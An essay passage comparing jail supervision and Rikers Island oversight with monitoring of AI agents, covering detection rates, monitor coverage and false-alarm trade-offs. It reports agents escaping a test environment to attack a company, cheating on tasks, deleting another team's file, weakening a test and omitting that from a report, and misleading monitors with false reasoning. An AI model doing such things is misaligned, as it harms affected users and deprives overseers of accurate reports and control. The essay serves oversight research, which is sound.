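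Planted problems also cover only what their designers thought of. Models can also show evaluation awareness, the belief, right or wrong, that they are being tested. An agent that suspects a test may not misbehave when given a planted opportunity.

Victims provide a second kind of independent list of incidents. A jail clinic treats a broken nose whether or not an officer wrote a report, and researchers can ask inmates in anonymous surveys whether anyone has attacked them.

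People outside a company can also discover what its agents did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and that OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. The order of the announcements doesn't show who noticed the attack first, but an outside victim's account is valuable because it doesn't depend on the agents' owner noticing anything.

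Victims mainly report harm they can see. Among the reports that Reward Hacking in the Wild collected, 622 concern destructive actions and only 45 concern tampering with tests. Agents may destroy things more often than they tamper with tests, but destruction is also easier to notice. A user will soon notice a missing folder, while the developer in the invoicing example might never learn about the edited test.

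A company can also audit a random sample of the runs that its monitor passed as clean. Suppose the monitor correctly flags 90 faulty runs out of 10,000, with no false alarms. Auditors closely examine 500 of the other 9,910 runs and find five more faulty ones. That 1 percent rate implies that the monitor missed about 99 faulty runs in total and caught a little under half. Because the auditors found only five, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 74 percent. The estimate also leaves out any faulty runs that the auditors fail to recognize.

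### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many fish in a later catch are marked. The same method works for faults when two sources report them separately.

Suppose that users report 60 genuine agent faults in a month and a monitor flags 90, and that 18 faults appear on both lists. Users found 18 of the monitor's 90, or 20 percent. If they found 20 percent of all faults, their 60 reports imply a total of 300. The general formula is:

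estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = (60 × 90) ÷ 18 = 300

The monitor found 18 of the 60 faults on the users' list, a detection rate of 30 percent. The two lists together contain 132 different faults, so about 168 of the estimated 300 are on neither. Because the lists share only 18 faults, chance alone makes that total uncertain, with a rough 95 percent range of 200 to 390.

The company has to remove false alarms first. If 20 of the monitor's 90 flags were false and none of those were on the users' list, the estimate would fall to about 233. Someone also has to decide whether a vague complaint and a flagged command refer to the same fault.

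The method assumes that the sources are independent, so that a fault on one list is as likely as any other to be on the other list. This assumption will often be wrong. Suppose there are 500 faults, of which 200 are too subtle for users or the monitor to notice. Among the other 300, users find 20 percent and the monitor finds 30 percent. The lists will again have 60 and 90 entries with 18 in common, and the estimate will again be 300, but the true detection rates are 12 and 18 percent. When both sources are more likely to find conspicuous faults, the estimated total is too low and both supervisors look better than they are.

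Dependence can also raise the estimate. If the monitor stops some runs before users see the result, users have nothing to report from those runs. Suppose they would otherwise have reported nine more of the monitor's 90 faults. Their list would have had 69 entries, 27 of them also found by the monitor, and the estimated total would have been 230 instead of 300.

A jail that compares its incident book with its clinic records will probably face the first kind of bias. The officer who takes an injured inmate to the clinic is often the one who writes the incident report, so the two records will overlap heavily, and staff will seem to know about more of the violence than they do. An inmate who hides an injury appears in neither record. The bias could well be larger under direct supervision, because the officer is closer at hand both to take inmates to the clinic and to write the reports.

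A single list is still enough to estimate how much remains undiscovered. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) does this for software bugs, using the number that have turned up exactly once. If many bugs on the list have appeared only once, others are probably still to come, but if most have appeared many times, users have probably met nearly all the common ones. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimated chance that a user's next encounter would be with an undiscovered bug averaged 29.3 percent, against a true figure of 27.7 percent.

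The estimate is too high on average, which is the safe direction for an error, but in that simulation it fell below the true value almost half the time. It also requires knowing how often users run into each bug, which ordinary bug reports don't record. It can't account for faults that users experience without recognising them.

### What the published AI figures measure

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each of 20 models goes through the same 25 scenarios, and its score is the share of runs in which it cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Faisal adds that the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, and that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1 percent, runs from 1.2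 to 7.8 percent. Small differences between models therefore mean little. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file of about nine gigabytes that another team was still using.

This test has a proper denominator, because Gray Swan knows how many runs there were. It estimates the actual amount of cheating in the equation above, at least for these scenarios. It doesn't measure how much of that cheating a user or a company's monitor would catch.

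A count of flags from agents at work has the opposite problem. Suppose two companies each run 10,000 tasks. The first company's model cheats in 0.8 percent of them, and its good monitor catches 75 percent of those 80 cheats, or 60. The second company's model cheats in 8 percent, and its poor monitor catches 6 percent of those 800 cheats, or 48. Anyone who compared the flag counts would prefer the second company because it has fewer flags.

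A monitor can miss a problem because it never received the record or because it failed to recognize the problem in it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) therefore treats coverage, whether the monitor receives the records, and capability, whether it recognizes problems in them, as separate claims for a developer to prove. Coverage is easier to measure. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside exercise that looked mainly at how much internal agent activity OpenAI's monitors covered and whether agents could disable them. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports the resulting coverage estimates as 99.2 percent for internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and roughly 75 to 94 percent for another large class of traffic.

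A monitor can only catch problems in the traffic it reads. If it catches 80 percent of the problems in that traffic but reads only 75 percent of all traffic, it catches 60 percent of problems overall. If it reads 94 percent, it catches about 75 percent. This assumes that problems are equally common in the traffic it doesn't read, which is optimistic if an agent can influence what the monitor receives.

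Monitors' ability to detect problems is much less certain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits "are poorly understood". The miss rates in *Blind to What They Can Fix* are for game-playing and server-management programs with known failures, so they give little idea of how many problems a monitor misses in agents doing real work.

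OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests of its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic. The simulated attacks are planted, and the audits could reveal misses in real work if they include runs that no monitor flagged. Recorded incidents are the weakest test because someone had to find each one before it could become a test case. A monitor can score well on them and still miss what every earlier monitor missed.

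## What supervisors learn through contact, and how many they can know

A jail officer who has learned how an inmate usually behaves can notice trouble that nobody has listed in advance. Suppose a man plays cards after lunch every day, and one afternoon he stays in his cell. He may have had bad news from court or caught a cold, so the change alone proves little. The officer then hears another inmate complain that somebody is taking newcomers' food, and hears a rumor about a debt. Together these suggest that the man is hiding from someone. The officer can test the idea by asking him why he skipped the game, and asking again the next day.

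Officers described parts of this process when Farbstein and Wener's team interviewed them in 1988. One officer at the Pima County jail worked in the same pod five days a week and knew almost everyone's name and habits. Staff at Ross Correctional Institution, a direct-supervision prison in Ohio, said inmates could not fake their behavior in front of an officer who spent six months on the unit. Officers at Roanoke City Jail, who watched from outside the pods, said things could happen in a room without their knowing. Inmates there had drilled at a window without staff hearing it.

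Any of these steps can fail. A newly posted officer has nothing to compare today's behavior with, and an inmate who knows about the debt may not want to be seen at the officer's desk. The interviews show only what officers believed they knew.

### Counting contacts in seven institutions

Farbstein and Wener's team measured how much contact officers had. At each institution, an observer sat in on two housing units for three to four hours and logged every exchange between staff and inmates or between staff members. The observer recorded who started each exchange, where it took place, its purpose, its tone on a scale from friendly to hostile, and its length in 30-second steps. The team collected nearly 1,500 observations.

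| Institution | Supervision | Exchanges started by inmates, per hour | Share between staff and inmates | Share between staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima County (jail) | Direct | 29.3 | 76% | 10% |
| Contra Costa County (jail) | Direct | 18.4 | 64% | 26% |
| Lieber, South Carolina (prison) | Direct | 23.5 | 65% | 30% |
| Ross, Ohio (prison) | Direct | 22.1 | 83% | 14% |
| Roanoke City (jail) | Indirect | 5.4 | 20% | 72% |
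| Northern State, New Jersey (prison) | Indirect | 11.1 | 76% | 24% |
| Riverfront State, New Jersey (prison) | Hybrid, with an open desk outside the units | 9.5 | 47% | 53% |

Most of the remaining exchanges were telephone calls. Inmates at the four direct-supervision institutions started 18 to 29 exchanges an hour, compared with 5 to 11 at the other three. At Roanoke, the extreme case, officers spent most of their time with one another, and 62 percent of the recorded interaction took place away from the living units. When officers talked with inmates, it was usually at the entrance to the unit, and the observers saw no such conversation last longer than a minute.

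Northern State doesn't fit a simple contrast between desk and booth. Its officers worked from a glass booth, yet the share of their interaction that was with inmates matched Pima's. The officer who toured the units rarely entered the booth, and so had little chance to chat with colleagues. At Riverfront, where the desk was open, the touring officer lingered beside it, and more than half of the interaction was between staff. Northern's officers interacted little with anyone, so their total contact with inmates was still low.

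Even under direct supervision, most exchanges were businesslike and lasted less than a minute. An officer who comes to know a unit probably does so through hundreds of small requests and remarks, with few long talks. Being observed may have changed what people said, although all the observers thought life on the units carried on as normal.

These figures measure contact rather than knowledge. The observers used one category for giving information, receiving it and asking for something, so a request for a razor counts the same as a warning about a fight, though an officer might learn more from the warning than from twenty requests. The observers also could not log what an officer learned by watching in silence.

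The hourly counts also don't account for how many inmates shared the officers' attention. A Pima pod held 36 inmates, so each started an exchange about every 75 minutes on average. At Contra Costa, which had about 100 inmates in a unit meant for 45, the average interval was nearly five and a half hours. It was roughly seven hours at Northern, where two officers covered about 80 men, and more than ten at Roanoke. These figures are rough because the number of inmates present during the observations is uncertain, but on this measure crowded Contra Costa was much closer to the booth at Northern than to Pima. The averages probably overstate how often most inmates at all of the institutions spoke to officers, since a few talkative inmates may account for many of the approaches and a quiet one could go for days without speaking to an officer.

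### What officers turn out to know

Few researchers have checked what officers know about inmates against an independent assessment of the same inmates. The existing studies were done in prisons and don't compare direct with indirect supervision, but they give some idea of how much officers learn from daily contact.

In one such check in 2003, researchers asked officers at Winchester prison in England which men on their wings fitted any of six descriptions, such as keeping away from everyone, behaving erratically or suddenly neglecting their hygiene. A psychiatrist then interviewed 50 of the men the officers picked and 50 others chosen at random from the same landings. Of the officers' 50, 19 had a severe mental illness and the other 31 all had a lesser disorder. None of the randomly chosen men had a severe mental illness.

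The officers had clearly noticed something real, but the result doesn't give a detection rate. Perhaps one man in 40 on those wings was severely ill. At that rate, more than a quarter of random groups of 50 would contain no cases, even if officers had missed almost everybody. The prison's mental health staff also already knew about some of the ill men, which may have influenced the officers' choices.

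Officers can also know the relevant facts without realizing what they mean. In another study of mentally ill prisoners, officers reported more accurately than clinical evaluators whether a prisoner was keeping up with treatment. But officers generally did not recognize withdrawal or failure to attend programs as a possible sign of illness. The Winchester questions may have worked partly because officers learned from them that isolation was worth mentioning.

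In *Is the Mask of Sanity Impenetrable?*, Pauli, Bermås and Liljeberg tested staff in Swedish high-security prisons on a harder task, recognizing psychopathic traits such as grandiosity and a lack of empathy. Staff attended a three-hour workshop and then rated 82 men on 33 traits. Experts separately scored the same men, using interviews and prison files. The correlation between the two total scores was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and could easily have arisen by chance. Staff did a little better on the traits visible in daily dealings. Their ratings correlated at 0.29 with the experts' scores for how a man treated other people, and at 0.23 with the scores for emotional coldness.

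On average, staff gave the most psychopathic quarter of the men lower scores than they gave the two middle quarters. The difference could be chance, but it is what we would expect if some of these men were good at charming the people around them. It could also have more ordinary causes. The experts' scale gives a lot of weight to a history of impulsive and criminal behavior, much of which happened before the staff met the man, and some raters did not know him well and had to ask a colleague.

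The men also filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and their answers correlated at 0.62 with the experts' scores. The questionnaire agreed with the experts far better than the staff who saw the men every day did. This comparison somewhat favors the questionnaire, because it and the expert interview both rely on what a man says about himself. Even so, the result counts against assuming that the person who spends the most time with someone knows the most about him, especially about traits he has reason to hide.

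*A Social Building?*, a Dutch study led by the criminologist Karin Beijersbergen, examined whether prisoners get on with officers, a step that comes before officers know them. It used a survey of 1,715 prisoners in 117 units of 32 remand centers. Pacific Standard's *How Prison Architecture Can Transform Inmates’ Lives* reports that, of the six layouts ranked, prisoners in panopticons were the least positive about their relations with officers, and those in campus layouts, which have small living units, were the most positive. The ranking takes account of the prisoners' backgrounds and the number of officers per prisoner.

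Beijersbergen's team suggested that the physical distance between staff and prisoners in a panopticon makes their relations more detached. This is plausible, but the panopticons were also old and gloomy and had many double cells, which could have affected relations too. Prisoners who think well of officers may tell them more, but the study did not test what officers knew. Beijersbergen also wanted further research before anyone used the Dutch results to design American prisons, because relations in Dutch prisons are generally informal and violence is much lower than in American ones.

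People's impressions of contact can also be wrong. In the 1988 visits, inmates at Roanoke rated officers higher for casual chat and counseling than inmates at the direct-supervision jails did, although observers had seen far less interaction at Roanoke. At the two New Jersey prisons, officers thought they talked with inmates fairly often, but inmates called the contacts occasional, so supervisors may have less contact than they think.

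### Sixty names

Direct-supervision pods usually had 46 to 60 beds, and officers told Farbstein and Wener that one person could learn the names and problems of about 60 inmates. Many of the pods the two researchers visited held more than 60, and officers in the crowded units said they were losing touch with the inmates.

Contra Costa added a second officer whenever a unit passed 65 inmates. This keeps the ratio of inmates to officers steady, but each officer still has to know more people as the unit grows. If 100 inmates share one open room with two officers, each officer has 100 people to learn, because any inmate may approach either officer. An inmate who dislikes one officer's answer can also try the other, who may not have heard the first conversation.

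The second officer also gave the first one somebody else to talk to. At Contra Costa, more than 70 percent of interaction took place at the officers' station, so inmates who wanted an officer had to go there. Staff told the researchers that officers had walked around the unit much more before the second one arrived. This claim rests on memory because nobody measured it at the time, though the touring officer at Riverfront behaved the same way. Lieber is a partial counterexample, because it had only one regular officer for each side of a building, yet 30 percent of interaction there was between staff. Supervisors and other visitors can therefore draw an officer away from inmates too.

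A second person can still easily help with watching, but each officer has to get to know a hundred inmates on their own. The Pima officer described a stream of interruptions from telephone calls, paperwork, nurses and volunteers, and sometimes asked the officer in the shared control station to watch the desk. The officer in the control station could do that without knowing any of the inmates.

Lack of time limits how well officers and inmates know each other as much as the number of inmates does. About six in ten of the Pima inmates who answered the survey had been in the jail for less than three months, and the jail moved its officers to a different post every three months. Officers thought that they and the inmates needed four or five days to get used to each other. The pod for new arrivals was the most crowded, with up to 80 people, and one officer compared the coming and going there to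 a bus stop.

The same officers said the crowded pod was easy to run. New arrivals didn't know what was going on and generally did as they were told, and much of the remaining work followed a fixed schedule. So an officer can keep a unit orderly while knowing very little about the people in it, at least for a while.

### What a supervisor needs in order to catch an agent's mistake

A person who starts work with an AI agent is in much the same position as an officer on the first day in a new pod. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe what that person needs, drawing on fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary lab tasks in a way that scientists would accept. They list four conditions for effective oversight:

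- Knowledge. The supervisor understands what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what the task requires.
- Observation. The supervisor can see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its final output.
- Control. The supervisor can limit which tools and data the agent uses and rule out certain courses of action.
- Intervention. The supervisor can step in early enough to pause, correct or undo the work.

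Intervention depends on the other three. Passi and Singh found that the companies building agents put most of their effort into intervention, and some into control, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what the agent has done. A person who has a pause button but doesn't know when to press it is like an officer in a booth who doesn't know that anything is wrong. Working in the pod gives an officer much of the necessary knowledge and observation.

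A supervisor who sees only the output can miss a problem, as one of the laboratory's tasks shows. The researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light went on and off, and software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate each fly's averages and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. Using a slower fly would have produced a wrong answer. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its result.

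The reviewers could recognize the shortcut because they knew how a biologist would do the calculation. Such knowledge also helped with a second task, in which the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher checked such work by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. These alternate in a walking fly, so if the plotted lines don't, something has already gone wrong. The check takes a few seconds and uses the officer's method of learning what is normal and looking for departures.

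A supervisor who relies on a familiar pattern also misses faults too small to disturb it. One programming language that the laboratory uses numbers the first frame 0, while another numbers it 1. If an agent passes data between them without allowing for this, every label shifts by one frame. The program runs without an error and the legs on the plot still alternate, but each label describes the wrong moment.

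Instructions affect how much a supervisor learns about an agent. The laboratory debated whether to give its agents a minimal prompt, with only the goal, the data and the desired output, or a maximal one that also laid out intermediate steps and supplied helper programs. The maximal prompt might supply so much of the solution that success would show little about the agent. The minimal one left the agent to choose its own method, which made its mistaken assumptions easier to see. In one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run. A developer who spells out every step of the invoicing fix may get a better fix, but won't learn how the agent handles a failing test without instructions.

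Passi and Singh also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and the failures are harder to spot. This seems right for supervisors who learn by contact. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 500 tasks, a developer who gives it five tasks a day will wait about 100 working days to see one, and will probably have stopped looking by then. Their evidence is a set of cases from close observation of one team, which show how errors get past skilled people but not how often.

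### Questioning an agent

An auditor can use conversation with an agent to search deliberately for problems. With the invoicing agent that edited a failing test, an auditor might start with an open question about what changed, move to narrower ones about the tests, and follow up wherever two answers conflict. Open questions can uncover problems the auditor hasn't thought of, and narrow ones make it harder for the agent to leave something out.

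Auditors can question an agent in ways that an officer can't question an inmate. If the developer has saved the conversation and still has access to the same model, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different question, and the agent won't remember the first attempt. The auditor can also ask many copies the same question. If each copy independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning the edited test, the chance that at least one of five copies mentions it is 83 percent. Asking more copies doesn't help if they all leave it out for the same reason.

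Software can also do the questioning. In an automated audit, one AI model plays a user over many turns, adapting to the agent's replies, and another model scores the conversations for signs of trouble. This makes thousands of conversations practical, but people may never read most of them. A person who sees only the scores has no more contact with the agent than someone who reads only a monitor's alerts.

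Questioning still depends on truthful answers, and Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own steps can be incomplete, deceptive or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They consider it a poor substitute for proper records. Models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, so a leading question may get one to admit to something it didn't do. An officer has the same trouble with inmates' answers but can check them against weeks of watching the inmate, which an auditor who knows an agent only through its answers can't do.

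So questioning is most useful when the auditor already has something to compare the answers with. In the fruit-fly case, a biologist could have asked the agent how it had averaged across the flies, and a one-line honest answer would have revealed the shortcut. But because the result looked right, the team would have needed some other reason to ask.

### A hundred and fifty actions a minute

One person can question one agent with some care, but companies often want one person to oversee many. Suppose a supervisor is responsible for 50 agents, and each agent takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, every 20 seconds. Together the agents take 150 actions a minute. A supervisor who needs 10 seconds to understand each action can follow six a minute, or 4 percent of the total. Following every action would take 25 people working without a break.

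Conversation doesn't solve the problem. If the supervisor spends two minutes talking with each agent in turn, a full round takes 100 minutes, and each agent takes 300 actions between conversations. The average Pima inmate goes nearly as long, about 75 minutes, between approaches to the officer, but he does far fewer things in that time that could cause serious harm, and the officer can see him for much of it.

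Reading a random sample of actions is more likely to catch a repeated mistake than a single one. A supervisor who reads 4 percent of actions has a 4 percent chance of catching one destructive command. If an agent makes the same kind of mistake in 20 separate actions, the chance of catching at least one is about 56 percent. Both figures assume that the supervisor recognizes the mistake on sight, which the fruit-fly case makes doubtful.

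Even a short task can produce a lot to read. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 29 minutes to read them, probably longer than it would take to look up the answer, and might still not know why one agent had accepted another's claim. Passi and Singh propose showing the supervisor a few cues chosen for the task, like the plot of the fly's legs, instead of the full log. A good cue could let one person watch more agents, though only for problems that change the cue.

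A second supervisor should help more here than a second officer did at Contra Costa, because the company can split the 50 agents into two separate groups, which an open dayroom doesn't allow. Each supervisor then has only 25 agents to know. The gain disappears if both supervisors are responsible for all 50, or if the two groups work on the same files and a problem in one starts in the other.

A supervisor may also have less to learn about 50 agents than about 50 inmates. If the agents are copies of one model doing similar work, they probably share many habits, so a supervisor who catches one of them weakening a test has a good reason to check the other 49. But an agent's performance can vary with its version and prompt, which is why the biology laboratory repeats its tests across both. When the company installs a new version of the model, all 50 agents may change on the same day, and what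 the supervisor has learned about their normal behavior may no longer apply to any of them.

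## What cameras, logs and automated monitors detect

The best argument for instrumentation is that software can record every action and another program can read the whole record, while a person who oversees 50 agents cannot read everything they do. The simpler equivalent in jails is a camera, which keeps recording while the officer is on the telephone or at the far end of the unit. Someone else can later check the officer's account against the footage. How many problems this uncovers depends heavily on who reviews the recordings and when.

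### Tracked rounds, cameras and crisis training

In the summer of 2009, three large American county jails each tried a different way to reduce violence. Researchers from the Urban Institute, a policy research organization in Washington, followed the results for 12 months, and La Vigne, Debus-Sherrill and colleagues (2011) summarized the work in *Preventing Violence and Sexual Assault in Jail*.

At one jail, officers were not making their rounds consistently. Administrators installed sensor buttons around the building, and a device that each officer carried logged the rounds. Sergeants reviewed the data for every shift. The equipment cost $25,365. The jail hired no one, but its staff spent about $192,000 worth of time on the system. Afterwards, many inmates thought there was less violence in the recreation area, less contraband and more safety overall. Supervisors liked the system better than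 line officers did, and some staff thought officers made the extra rounds carelessly.

Officers at this jail also used force 175 fewer times in the first 12 months. La Vigne and colleagues suggest that more routine contact with inmates may have changed how officers responded to threats. If so, the tracking system worked partly by getting officers to spend more time near inmates. But results from the incident reports conflicted, and other things at the jail changed during the year, so the cause is uncertain.

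Another jail installed cameras to cover blind spots. The equipment and installation cost $54,740, and staff time for planning the system and reviewing the footage cost about $30,260. Staff watched the video of every incident and a random selection of other footage each month. In surveys after the change, inmates thought that violence and sexual activity were less likely, and a smaller percentage had received threats or been in fights. They were unsure whether the cameras made them safer overall. The number of reported incidents did not change.

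The remaining jail trained its officers to calm tense situations and to recognize mental illness and signs of self-harm. Officers were more confident afterward, and some staff thought inmates became more cooperative. During the study, however, the jail switched from holding maximum-security inmates to holding mainly people who needed daily medication, so the researchers could not compare incidents before and after. The training was the only one of the three changes aimed at how officers talk with inmates, so the study can't show whether better conversation or better recording has more effect.

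La Vigne and colleagues point out that better detection at the two jails with new equipment could have hidden a real fall in violence. Inmates' survey answers about threats and fights give this idea some support at the jail with cameras, because they don't depend on what officers wrote down. But jail populations turn over quickly, so different inmates probably answered the earlier and later surveys.

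Downey, Debus-Sherrill and La Vigne (2017), in *CCTV in jail housing*, analyzed cameras in the housing units of a jail in a large eastern city, probably the same installation. They surveyed 101 inmates, interviewed 14 staff and examined records on rule-breaking, self-harm and use of force from the 56 months before the cameras and the 12 months after. Inmates' perceptions of safety changed, but a statistical test for a shift in the monthly figures found no effect on reported incidents. Better detection may again have hidden a real decline. Downey and colleagues also suggest that the jail did not combine the cameras with more effective monitoring. Cameras that staff have little time to watch give a jail better evidence after a fight, but may not help it detect more fights.

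Staff attitudes affect how a jail or prison uses its recordings. Line officers at the jail with cameras thought that managers used them more to watch officers than to watch inmates. Inzana, Kaur and colleagues (2024) interviewed staff and residents at a medium-security prison in the Midwest for *Cameras Help, but Hurt* and found similar resentment. Staff valued footage for holding residents accountable but thought that using it to discipline staff was a misuse. This objection is awkward because footage in New York City's jails has added more to the written record about officers' conduct than about anything else.

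### What the video showed on Rikers Island

In the housing areas of New York City's jails, most of which are on Rikers Island, a "B" officer works on the floor among the detainees, an "A" officer sits in a secure control room, and fixed cameras record the unit. After a death, the Board of Correction, a city oversight body, reviews the video along with the officers' logbooks, so its investigations are a fairly direct check on what the officer on the floor reports.

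*Third Report and Recommendations on 2025 Deaths* (Gray, 2026) covers three deaths from November and December 2025. In one man's housing area, the logbook listed a tour every 30 minutes, but video showed that the officer had not toured as required. In another housing area, detainees covered two cameras with tissues while the floor officer was away for 18 minutes. When the officer returned, a detainee was crawling along the floor towards a cell, and the officer did not appear to ask why. Logbook entries from about that time read "nothing to report". Aramis Furse, a 32-year-old detainee on the unit, died early the next morning.

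On the evening before the third man, Edwin Ramos, died, the floor officer was on the unit for most of the shift. Other detainees appeared to light something resembling a cigarette and put it out before the officer reached them on a tour. An hour later they lit another during a tour. The camera recorded all of it, but they evidently paid more attention to the officer.

Investigators found the same mismatch between logbooks and video in earlier cases. Prison Legal News describes a death in a mental health unit in August 2025. The video showed a guard leaving the post for nearly two hours, but the log listed a cell check every 30 minutes. Rayman, a New York Daily News reporter, writes that the Board also found inaccurate logbook entries when it investigated five deaths from the first three months of 2025.

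These cases are a strong reason not to rely on officers' own accounts of how well they supervised. The officer was often somewhere else, so the cases don't show that an attentive officer in the unit learns little. The sample is also biased, because the Board investigates units where somebody has died.

The footage was much less useful for raising the alarm. Starting at about 11 p.m., detainees repeatedly stopped at Furse's cell to check on him. The fixed cameras recorded these visits for almost three hours, but the officer called for medical help only at about 2 a.m., after detainees reported that Furse was making strange noises. In Ramos's case, too, another detainee appears to have alerted the officer on the floor. Furse might have received help sooner if someone had been watching the cameras live, or if a program had flagged repeated visits to one cell door after lock-in.

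### Tapped sensors and unchecked cells

Steve Martin, the Nunez Independent Monitor, tracks conditions in the city's jails for a federal court. His *Status Report* (2025) uses a broader sample, covering July to December 2024, and is more favorable to officers on whether they report using force. Supervisors reported 3,560 incidents in those six months. Health staff filed 52 reports of their own, and investigators were already looking into 50 of those incidents. The Legal Aid Society, which represents detainees, submitted 12 allegations, and the department already had all of them on record. Martin's team concluded that officers seldom fail to report force.

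That outside check is limited. Of 144 incidents in clinic areas, only 12 led to a report from health staff, though health staff may not have seen them all. Officers were more reliable in reporting that an incident had happened than in describing it. Witnesses, injuries and video make it hard for an officer to leave out a whole incident, but details are still easy to omit. Investigators found problems with the written reports in 26 percent of the 3,015 initial investigations they closed, and Martin's team often read reports that were vague, incomplete or inconsistent with the evidence.

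Rikers also has an electronic check on rounds, much like the one in the Urban Institute study. Officers tap a wand on sensors around the unit. The department's own auditors found officers who tapped the sensor without checking that the people in the cells were safe. In 34 random audits in the second half of 2024, auditors found staff off post in 20 and tours that were not meaningful in 14. The wand data show that an officer walked through the unit, but the court wanted officers to look into the cells.

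An agent's logs can mislead in the same way. In the invoicing example, the log correctly shows that every test passed, but they all passed only because the agent had weakened one of them. A company that watches only the pass rate would miss that change.

The wand data was of little use to the department, even as a record of walking. The department could not calculate how many units met their target number of tours on a given day. An office listed every tour and sent the list to each jail, where staff investigated the late ones, often by watching hours of video. These investigations led to 1,291 referrals for corrective interviews, but the department kept no data on whether the interviews took place.

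Managers' reviews of force were more productive. Managers review nearly every use of force soon after it happens, and in the second half of 2024 they found rule violations or mistakes in 47 percent of incidents. But the department's investigators concluded that managers missed 33 percent of avoidable incidents in 2024, up from 21 percent in 2023. Managers missed these even though they knew which incidents to examine. They may have been lenient because they were judging their own staff, or they may have overlooked things.

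Martin's later reports describe little improvement. *Rikers Island still mired in violence as receivership looms* (Kaye, 2026) summarizes one that mainly covers the first half of 2025, when officers frequently abandoned their posts and kept incomplete logbooks. It also describes an officer who stepped into a janitor's closet, out of view of the hall cameras, and coated the sole of his boot with pepper spray. He then put the boot in front of the face of a shackled man who had been convulsing. Kaye's later article, *New Rikers leadership earns praise, but violence persists, report says*, covers Martin's report on the second half of the year. Fifteen detainees died in 2025, and in many of those cases no officer was making rounds or working in the area.

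### How a monitor reads an agent's record

An AI monitor does automatically what the Rikers managers do by hand. It typically follows written instructions describing the behavior to look for and scores each session, perhaps from 0 to 100, on how likely or how serious a problem is. Sessions that score above a threshold the company chooses go to a person, or to a slower, more thorough model that decides whether a person should look.

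The monitor's score depends on which records it reads. The agent's actions, such as commands and file edits, are the hardest to fake, and in the invoicing example they are enough to reveal the edited test. A monitor that also reads the agent's output, here the brief report to the developer, can detect that the report omits the edit.

The agent's written reasoning can help explain an ambiguous action. If the agent wrote that the failing test was based on an outdated tax rule, a reviewer can check that in a minute. If it wrote that removing one case was the quickest way to make the test pass, the reviewer has found the problem. Reading the reasoning should remove many false alarms and uncover some problems that the actions alone would not show, such as an agent looking for a way around a restriction and failing to find one.

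When a monitor reads an agent's reasoning, a plausible but false explanation could lead it to drop a correct flag, just as an inmate with a good story can satisfy an officer. A company can reduce this risk by scoring each session twice, once from the actions alone and once with the reasoning included, and reviewing the session if either score is high. A false explanation then can't lower the score based on actions alone, but the company gives up some of the reduction in false alarms that comes from including the reasoning.

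### Eleven false alarms for every real fault

Because serious faults are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be false alarms even when its accuracy figures look good. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 agent sessions contains a serious fault, and that a monitor detects 90 percent of faulty sessions and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of clean ones. In 100,000 sessions, it would flag 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 8 percent of its 1,089 flags would be correct.

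The company can move the threshold. The other two rows in this table are invented to show the kind of trade that follows.

| Threshold | Faults flagged, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Review time at 5 minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 98 | 4,995 | 2% | 424 hours |
| Middle | 90 | 999 | 8% | 91 hours |
| Strict | 60 | 50 | 55% | 9 hours |

Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one finds eight more faults but takes 333 more hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fault can do. A company might accept it for agents that can delete customer data, but probably not for agents that tidy spreadsheets.

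Adding a second check usually works better than setting a stricter threshold. Suppose a more thorough model rereads the 1,089 flagged sessions, keeps 95 percent of the real faults and drops 95 percent of the false alarms. About 86 real faults and 50 false alarms remain, so reviewers need only 11 hours, and most of the sessions they read contain real faults. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. Otherwise, more of the false alarms will remain.

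Human reviewers also miss some faults. A reviewer who has just dismissed eleven false alarms may well skim the twelfth flag. If reviewers wrongly dismissed a third of the real faults the monitor flagged, about the share of avoidable incidents that the Rikers managers missed, the share of faults caught at the middle threshold would fall from 90 percent to 60, but the monitor's own statistics would not change.

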